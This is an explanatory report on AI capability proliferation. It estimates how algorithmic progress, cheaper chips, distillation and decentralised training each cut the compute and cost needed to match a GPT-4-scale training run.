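# Decentralised AI and the Spread of Advanced Capabilities: Estimating What Pooled Training, Distillation, Better Algorithms and Cheaper Hardware Each Add

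## What capability proliferation is and what has to be estimated

Capability proliferation is the growth in the number and variety of actors who can build, obtain or run an AI system with a given ability. The ability usually appears first in frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given date, which few organisations can afford to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), another developer commonly reproduces or improves on a new result one to two years after it is announced.

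Writers on AI policy name four causes of capability proliferation. Researchers find methods and data that reach the same performance with less computing (algorithmic progress). Chips improve, so the same money buys more computing (hardware price-performance). A developer can train a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. And many owners can pool their computers over the internet to train or run a model that none could handle alone (decentralised training and deployment).

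The faster a capability spreads, the less time anyone has to prepare for it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between when a large developer reaches a new capability and when many poorer groups can reproduce it. We need to estimate how long that period lasts for a particular capability and how much each cause of the spread shortens it.

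### How developers make a language model, and what it costs to run one

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. How it assigns these probabilities depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Most parameters are "weights", the strengths of the connections inside the network.

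Developers set those numbers in stages. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, predicting what comes next, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the predictions more accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is awkward to use. Post-training then adds skills such as following instructions or reasoning in steps, by showing the model good answers or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check. This stage usually takes less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers. It takes more computing than it used to, because many recent models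 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, explains the six. A pass forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about four more.

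*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion), usually written in the field as 5.9e23.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of parameters. The compute used to train Chinchilla could therefore generate roughly 4.2 trillion tokens, and an actor with a millionth of that compute could generate 4.2 million, as much text as a few dozen novels. As *Frontier AI Regulation* points out, far more actors have the resources to misuse a frontier model than to create one.

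In the formula, N counts only the parameters in use when the model is a "mixture-of-experts", which sends each token through only part of the network. C covers the final training run but not the experiments and failed attempts before it, which are large. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, written after two Chinese developers listed on the stock market, puts final runs at a minority of spending on research computing. A developer can also use the same C to train a big model on little data or a small model on a lot. The lowest error for a given C comes at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they want a small model that is cheap to run. The developer pays extra once, but everyone who runs the model afterwards pays less, so the model spreads further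 if its weights get out.

### Three ways to come to hold a capability

An actor can train its own model. OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the leading language model, in May 2020. By that December, its rival DeepMind appears to have had Gopher, which did better than GPT-3 across a wide range of standard tests, though DeepMind announced it only a year later.

An actor can also copy a model through its outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University collected sample answers from one of OpenAI's models and used them to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA. The resulting model, Alpaca, was a rough imitation of ChatGPT and cost less than $600 to make. That figure excludes Meta's cost of pre-training LLaMA, and the researchers could have achieved very little for $600 without LLaMA or a similar model.

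The remaining way is to obtain a trained model's weights and run them. Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, but within about a week users had posted them on several websites. Meta later published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, making it an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download. Once weights have been released, leaked or stolen, nobody can recall the copies.

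*Frontier AI Regulation* gives the timings for Gopher, Alpaca and LLaMA in a table of examples and warns that they may not be typical. They still show how much the route matters, since capabilities took seven months to spread by training, three months by copying and one week by download.

A customer who pays to send questions to a company's model through an API, an interface that lets other software use the model, uses the capability without possessing the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) counts this access as a form of diffusion too, but one in which the developer keeps control and can add safeguards or charge a fee. Such access matters here mainly because it provides outputs that someone could use to copy the capability.

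The four causes act on these routes in different places.

| Cause | Train a model | Copy one through its outputs | Download and run one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Fewer operations for the same performance | Better students for the same effort | Smaller models do the same work |
| Hardware price-performance | More operations per dollar | A small saving, since the copying run is short | More machines can hold and run the weights |
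| Distillation | Little direct effect on pre-training | The method itself | Small students that fit on modest machines |
| Decentralised training and deployment | Many owners together muster enough machines | Pooled post-training of an existing base model | Pooled machines run a model too big for any one of them |

Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of a given result. Pooled training instead divides the cost among more people, and the number of operations stays the same or rises. Its contribution therefore depends on how many machines people bring and how well those machines work together, so nobody can express it as a percentage saved per year.

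### Centralised, distributed and decentralised training

The difference between "distributed" and "decentralised" training matters for proliferation, though people often use the words as synonyms. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, classify training runs by the number of parties and the number of sites. Their example of centralised training is xAI's Grok 3, which one party trained at one site. Their example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI alone trained across several data centres. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, which many contributors trained at many sites. Their diagram has only a question mark for the remaining combination, many parties at one site.

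Both newer kinds of training rely on the same advance, low-communication training, in which copies of the model learn separately for long stretches and exchange updates only occasionally, but the motives for using them differ. By mid-2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, and a company that cannot get that much electricity at one site has good reason to spread the work over several. That helps the leading firms stay ahead. Only decentralised training could bring in people who own a few chips each, so only it bears directly on who can build a model.

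Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for training without a central coordinating entity, but they acknowledge that no training protocol had fully achieved this, and in their conference slides the criterion is followed by "(to be achieved)". INTELLECT-1 does not meet the criterion on a strict reading. A looser definition, in which many owners contribute computers over the internet under little or no central control, fits the existing cases better. Some projects are also permissionless, meaning anyone may join without prior approval.

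Other publications use "distributed" and "decentralised" differently. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "distributed compute" covers any job that several processors, servers or data centres share. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) cites the engineer Paul Baran, who defined a distributed network as one in which every point connects with its peers, without a hierarchy. His definition is closer to what Kryś and colleagues mean by "decentralised".

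They argue that decentralised AI could be one of the major drivers of proliferation, alongside distillation, algorithmic progress and hardware efficiency. It offers another path to unrestricted models, which would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. It also lets a wider range of people contribute, perhaps with consumer graphics cards, and post-training, which unlocks much of a model's strength, suits machines with slow connections. They cite Pilz and colleagues in support, but that work models falling costs from hardware and algorithms, so they base their claim about decentralised training on their own reasoning and a few early runs.

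They don't say how far the trend will scale, and they leave a precise estimate of the largest possible decentralised run to future work, so "major" is their hypothesis about the size of an effect they had not yet measured. They also expect the big data-centre companies to keep leading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that decentralised training, together with distillation and distributed compute, makes powerful systems more accessible to less well-resourced actors, but it doesn't quantify the effect either.

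### What an estimate has to fix first

To measure proliferation, we must specify which capability is spreading and how to recognise it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, an objective metric such as a model's error in predicting text, from capabilities, the real-world problems the model can solve. Trends in computing predict performance fairly well, but policymakers worry about capabilities, which can appear abruptly as performance gradually improves. Even if we could forecast that a university's model will reach a given prediction error in 2028, we would not yet know whether it could find flaws in banking software.

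Estimates also need an equally careful definition of the actor. Pilz and colleagues distinguish three kinds: large compute investors, who push the frontier; secondary actors, such as companies that spend heavily on training without trying to lead; and compute-limited actors, such as academics, individuals and small collaborative projects. It has to be clear whether a dollar budget includes the experiments before the final run. Skill has to be considered separately from compute, since large-scale training is difficult engineering and having many chips does not guarantee a good model.

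The estimate also needs a date and a definition of what that date marks, because the first outside group may reach a capability years before the hundredth does. An early date does not mean that the leaders have lost their lead, since cheaper computing helps them advance too.

The phrase "GPT-4 level" leaves most of this unsettled, though it sounds precise. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, a software developer's review of the year, used it for rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between competing answers. He counted 70 models from 18 organisations ranked above the original GPT-4, and he had run models he considered GPT-4 class on a laptop from 2023. Epoch AI instead listed models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Its list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models from around a dozen developers. DeepSeek,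 Alibaba and Princeton University are among Willison's 18 organisations but are not on Epoch AI's list.

The number of actors that have reached GPT-4 level depends on how they are counted. By test scores, there are 18 and rising, and the only equipment needed is a laptop. By training compute, there are a dozen, all companies with enormous data centres, even though this count was made later. The ranking by compute also depends partly on test scores, because Epoch AI often inferred training compute from benchmark results when developers had published too little, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

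### A GPT-4-scale run as the reference case

The estimates that follow use a single training run of about 2e25 FLOP as their reference case, regardless of who carries it out or how good the resulting model is. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about that much compute to train: 2.1e25 FLOP, or about 36 times as much as Chinchilla. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 1e25 FLOP. The run took 90 to 100 days and, according to press reports cited by Pilz and colleagues, cost up to $100 million.

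OpenAI has never confirmed the compute figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated it from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Its methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of the least certain class of estimate, where the true value may be higher or lower by a factor of 31. This uncertainty doesn't affect the reference case, which is defined as 2e25 FLOP.

Training at GPT-4's scale is also a modest target by now. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. A group that only wanted to match GPT-4's performance of March 2023 would no longer need 2e25 FLOP, judging by the models that run on Willison's laptop. Matching GPT-4's training compute and matching its performance are therefore separate targets, and the gap between them widens as algorithms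 improve.

Some calculations need a model size as well as a compute total. At 20 tokens per parameter, 2.1e25 FLOP corresponds to a standard model with about 420 billion parameters, trained on about 8.4 trillion tokens. Both numbers are calculated from the formula, and GPT-4's actual design, which OpenAI kept secret, may be quite different.

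## Estimating how fast training costs fall through better algorithms and cheaper chips

In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues use this example to introduce two causes that multiply each other, cheaper chips and better algorithms. If i is the sum invested, the performance p is

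p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance.

The reported trends in chips and algorithms come close to explaining the fall in the ImageNet training price. Chips doubled in price-performance about every two years, a factor of 4 between 2017 and 2021. Better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months, a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together these would cut the price about 160-fold, and it fell at least 200-fold, so better algorithms account for most of the fall.

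Algorithmic progress is harder to measure for language models. Repeating a frontier training run every year with the latest methods would be too expensive, so researchers infer the rate of progress from models that differ in many ways at once. Their estimates range from less than 2x to about 60x a year. Estimates for hardware range only from roughly 1.4x to 1.5x a year.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

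Developers can reach the same performance with fewer operations by improving the architecture, the optimiser, the rest of the training recipe or the training text. Starting in 2017, for example, language modelling moved from the LSTM architecture, which reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which relates all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch, and the rest of the recipe includes how large those adjustments are at each stage. The Chinchilla ratio improved the recipe by correcting an earlier rule, known as Kaplan scaling, which made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Developers can improve the text by filtering out junk or writing new examples aimed at the skills they want.

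In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because better data isn't really an algorithm. Most estimates cannot separate improvements in data from improvements in methods, so they include both.

These studies all express progress as a saving in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a new method's gain as f(C) if training with C / f(C) operations matches what the old method achieves with C. A method that needs a quarter of the compute therefore has a gain of 4. The gain is written as a function of C because it may be far larger in a big run than in a small one. Nearly all the other studies use a single number that grows by the same factor each year, whatever the size of the run.

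### Fitting a curve to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the figure that people quote most often, about 3x a year. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and recorded how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla work,

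L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N its parameters and D its training tokens. The other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

They then modelled progress as if N and D grew by a fixed percentage every year, so that a billion parameters in 2020 were as effective as a larger number in 2015. If better methods double both effective N and effective D every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months, because compute is proportional to N × D. They compared around 90 versions of this model and chose one with a doubling time of 8.4 months and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

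The estimate covers only pre-training, and only up to 2023. It also assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, so that two laboratories publishing in the same month have equally good ones. Ho, one of the two lead authors, now calls this assumption clearly false. He reports an argument by another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Laboratories with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, so the effects of the two are easily confused in a statistical model.

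Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this. They first needed a measure of performance that would last, since a benchmark that no model can pass one year may be too easy two years later. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on one common scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then related capability to training compute:

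capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is what a developer gains from compute alone, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer built to the same recipe isolates k. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data for this. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

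That calculation depends heavily on twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family alone would give 4x and the LLaMA 3.1 family 20x, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. Their full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. They had too little data to test whether progress is equally fast at every size of training run, so they assumed that it is.

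### Tracking the cheapest model at each level

Someone who only wants to match an existing model can use a simpler measure, the smallest training run that has matched it so far. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks that minimum from 2023 to 2025. The paper is by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It combines Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, the team fitted a line through the models that set a new low for training compute.

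The median decline across these lines is 16x a year. The mean, which MIRI weighted towards the levels it trusted most, is nearly 60x a year. Declines at individual levels range from 2x a year at 50 points to about 30,000x a year at 45 points.

Grok 3 partly explains the larger number. It was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and xAI trained it with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with perhaps a tenth as much compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line is implausibly steep because it covers only seven months.

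The line at 20 points is more useful for the reference case. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index and was probably the first model above 20. Eight models define this line between March 2023 and July 2025, and it falls by 8.6x a year. At that rate, GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP would fall to about 1.4e23 by July 2025. MIRI repeated the fit with each model removed in turn, and the rate stayed between about 8x and 33x a year.

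Two Alibaba models illustrate the fall in training costs. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on MIRI's comparison of the two. But it costs more to run because it reasons at length before it answers. Higher running costs can offset part of what a developer saves in training, and MIRI's measure leaves them out.

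Several objections were raised in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Developers may aim recent models at the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into the training data. For many older models, Artificial Analysis had only estimated the scores. One critic thought the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. MIRI removed both and again got a median of 16x, with a mean of 44x, and the critic withdrew the point. The same critic still preferred a slower rate for catch-up itself, but forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold in a year.

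MIRI's own estimate for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of using a model falls by only 5x to 10x a year for a given benchmark score, which MIRI took as weak evidence against its highest rates.

### Taking improvements out one at a time

To find out which inventions had produced the gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute the models then needed to reach the same error. Most components changed the compute needed by less than 2x. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced it by 7.9x, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Improvements overlap, so multiplying a list of published gains gives too high a total.

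With rough allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (programs that split text into tokens), the total came to about 76x. They compared this with the 22,000x that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a series of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that an early transformer recipe has a 352x advantage over the LSTM at 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The Chinchilla correction, which is also worth more in larger runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about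 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The 352x figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, since the LSTM runs, as Ho points out, stayed below 1e17 FLOP. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues concede that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as transformers. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, and other researchers had already found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech modelling.

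If gains do depend on scale, then some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from growing training budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical blog post, gives a hypothetical case in which the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM in runs the size of 2018's and 10N times as efficient in runs the size of 2025's. A method like that of the 2024 paper would then show a tenfold improvement over those years even if nobody had changed the algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual model misspecified for the same reason. Its extreme alternative is a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them.

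Small actors would have gained much less than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone with only 1e16 FLOP of compute may have gained about 20x from better algorithms over a decade. Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would give 32x over the same length of time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment that also varied the data. They chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer text saved 12x in compute and newer recipes saved 3.7x. The newest recipe and text together improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. That is less than the 44x from multiplying the two separate savings,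 so here too the savings overlap.

Patel and Han expect their rate to understate progress in large runs. Many changes to the training recipe since 2019 saved few operations but kept large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. But careful filtering may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on junk. Patel and Han tested only public text, mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and not the private data that leading companies buy or generate. The gains from filtering are also limited because the stock of web text is finite.

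### Which rate suits a latecomer

These studies measured different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, and the two sets of experiments cover small pre-training runs. The benchmark-based studies also include some post-training improvements, which have been large. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

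They also differ in whose progress they track. A leading company wants to know how much further its methods will advance the frontier, while a latecomer wants to match what others have already achieved. The latecomer's task is easier because it knows the result is possible, may know roughly how it was done, and can train on text written by stronger models.

MIRI's question is therefore the right one for proliferation, but its estimate includes distillation. A student model's training compute doesn't include the compute that went into its teacher, so MIRI's lines treat distillation as a very efficient training run. Only someone who can get good outputs from a stronger model benefits from that saving. Using 16x a year as the rate for algorithms and then adding a saving for distillation counts some of it twice. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled, so their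 6x is a better measure of the contribution of algorithms and data alone. It is still imperfect, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

The savings from some algorithms depend on the scale of training, which is a reason to choose a lower rate of improvement. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always 2x better than they are. Rates that reach back to 2012 include the gain from adopting transformers, but GPT-4 was already a transformer, so someone who wants to match it cannot get that gain again. Moving to a smaller run also gives up part of any saving that grows with size.

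For a group that trains from scratch with good public methods, 3x to 6x a year seems a reasonable range. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, gives a similar range of 2x to 5x a year. The two models took about as much compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. That is close to the 8.6x at GPT-4's level in MIRI's data, where developers could use any available help. The figures of 16x and above come from short periods soon after a capability level was first reached, so they are poor guides to longer periods.

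### Cheaper chips

Chips have published speeds and mostly known prices, so hardware progress can be estimated without a theory of what makes a model good. Epoch AI finds that the performance AI buyers get per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

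Other measures give slightly lower rates. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the speed per dollar of graphics chips used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year. Rahman looked at speed alone in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and found that it grew 36% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers.

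Using shorter numbers also lowers training costs, because chips can usually multiply them faster. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which specialised hardware, including support for shorter formats, improved price-performance by up to a factor of 10. Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes much of this gain because it is based on bit-operations, the number of operations times the length of the numbers. If a chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, its bit-operations per second stay the same, but a developer whose training run tolerates the shorter format would finish in half the time.

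That kind of saving cannot continue indefinitely, since no format can be shorter than one bit. It is also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys chips that handle shorter numbers, and its engineers spend months adapting the training method so that the model's performance doesn't drop. The company may report the saving as better algorithms, while an outsider has already included it in the price-performance of the new chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this happened in an estimate of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

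Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace, doubling about every two years for leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs up to 1.4e12 operations per second for each watt. At that efficiency, 2.1e25 FLOP would take about 4 gigawatt-hours. Real runs don't reach a chip's top speed, and at an assumed 40% of it the chips would use about 10 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs around $1 million, a small part of a bill of up to $100 million. Over 100 days, the chips would draw a steady 4 megawatts before cooling, and a small group would find it harder to secure that much power than to pay for it.

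The price a buyer pays for computing power depends on the market as well as on engineering. Google's TPU v6e offers the best value in Epoch AI's data, but most spending goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high. The average buyer therefore gets less for a dollar than the best chip could provide. AI servers also need large amounts of fast memory, and when memory is scarce, as in 2026, a server can become more expensive even though its chips have improved. A latecomer who rents faces prices that follow demand, and a 50% increase would cancel a full year of the 49% trend. The trend is therefore more reliable as an average over several years than as a forecast for the next one.

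### A GPT-4-scale run after three years

If only hardware improves, the reference run still takes 2.1e25 FLOP, but after three years of 49% annual gains each dollar buys 3.3 times as many operations. A $100 million bill then falls to about $30 million, or to between $22 million and $40 million across Epoch AI's confidence interval.

The table gives the compute needed in March 2026 to match GPT-4's March 2023 performance if only algorithms improve, at each of the published rates.

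| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han: public recipes and text, small runs | 1.57x | 5.4e24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues: gains since LSTMs, extrapolated | 2.1x | 2.3e24 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 7.8e23 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues: known distilled models left out | 6x | 1e23 |
| MIRI: models at GPT-4's level | 8.6x | 3.3e22 |
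| MIRI: median of all levels | 16x | 5.1e21 |
| MIRI: weighted mean of all levels | 60x | 9.7e19 |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, the run needs slightly more compute than Chinchilla's training did. At 6x a year, it needs about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute. Both savings are far larger than the saving from hardware. Algorithms and chips contribute about equally only at Patel and Han's rate.

Pilz and colleagues call this falling cost of a fixed result the access effect, because it lets more actors reach the same performance. Its counterpart, the performance effect, is that everyone gets a better result from a fixed budget. At 6x a year, a company that uses 2.1e25 FLOP again three years later gets a model that would have taken about 4.5e27 FLOP with 2023 methods.

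The bottom row extends a catch-up rate for too long. It implies that by March 2026 a single H100, working at 40% of its top speed, could have trained a match for GPT-4 in about three days. MIRI's own line for GPT-4's level was still more than a thousand times higher than that amount of compute in July 2025. Ho has a similar worry about his estimate of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data and scale-dependence explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure the numbers add up.

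GPT-2 also provides a rare check over a long period, because it was small enough for someone to train a new model that matches it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy did this with a model called nanochat, which matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. His training run cost $73, and he estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting the software to the machine and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or about 1.9x a year.

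This is far below MIRI's rates, but both could be right. The first model to reach a new level is often wasteful, as Grok 3 was, and later developers can remove the waste quickly. After that, further savings have to come from new ideas or better data, so catch-up would be fastest in the first year or two and then slow down. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, so savings that depend on scale would hardly show up in it. Either way, a rate measured over two years shouldn't be compounded over ten.

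Another common error is to assume that every developer has the best recipe. The lowest point on a line like MIRI's comes from the most efficient team at the time, and other teams may need far more compute for the same result. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to develop methods and keep them secret. Companies also buy data that a small group could not afford, and Ho notes that one supplier, Surge AI, was already taking in more than $1 billion a year. Money for compute also helps developers find new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

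A group that is a year behind the best methods needs more compute to reach the same capability, by a factor equal to one year's improvement in those methods. If methods improve 6x a year, after three years the best teams can match GPT-4 with about 1e23 FLOP, while a group a year behind needs about 6e23. At 3x a year, the best teams need 7.8e23 and the group a year behind needs 2.3e24. Whether developers publish what they learn therefore matters more when progress is faster.

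## Estimating what distillation saves and what it fails to transfer

The rate of 6x a year for algorithms and data excludes known distilled models, so distillation can add a further saving. The size of that saving depends mostly on what the student model could already do and how many of the teacher's abilities it has to match.

### What a student learns from

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that actually came next. In the original form of distillation, the student instead sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. After "The patient had a high", the text may continue with "fever", but a good teacher also gives "temperature" a high probability and "bicycle" almost none, so the student learns more than it would from one word. Training adjusts the student to reduce

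L = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S(a) is the student's. The "temperature" τ flattens both sets of probabilities when it is above 1, so that unlikely tokens count for more. For a given teacher, L is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, but companies don't normally provide them for closed ones. Someone copying a closed model therefore collects its written answers and trains the student to predict them, as if they were ordinary text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026) that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this method, though most people now call it distillation.

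A teacher model's answers are much more useful if they include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the outputs of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces. The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored under 1% on GSM8K, which is so low that part of the gain there may come from learning to format answers as the test expects.

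Training a student on incomplete traces can work worse than training it without any. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on full traces completed 41.5% of its website tasks. A student trained without traces completed 33.6%, and one trained on traces cut to 250 characters completed 26.8%, perhaps because it learned to break off in the middle of a thought. Some companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to make copying harder. Students in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries, so summarising makes the copied text less useful for training but doesn't make it useless.

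### What a student must already have

DeepSeek provided the best-known example of distilled reasoning in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. It also trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 written examples, most of them generated by R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares these models' scores with R1's on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

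| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek shrank its model about 25-fold with a modest drop in its MATH score. But the smallest student scored nearly two-thirds lower than the teacher on AIME, and its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A student's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to how much of the teacher's ability it has acquired.

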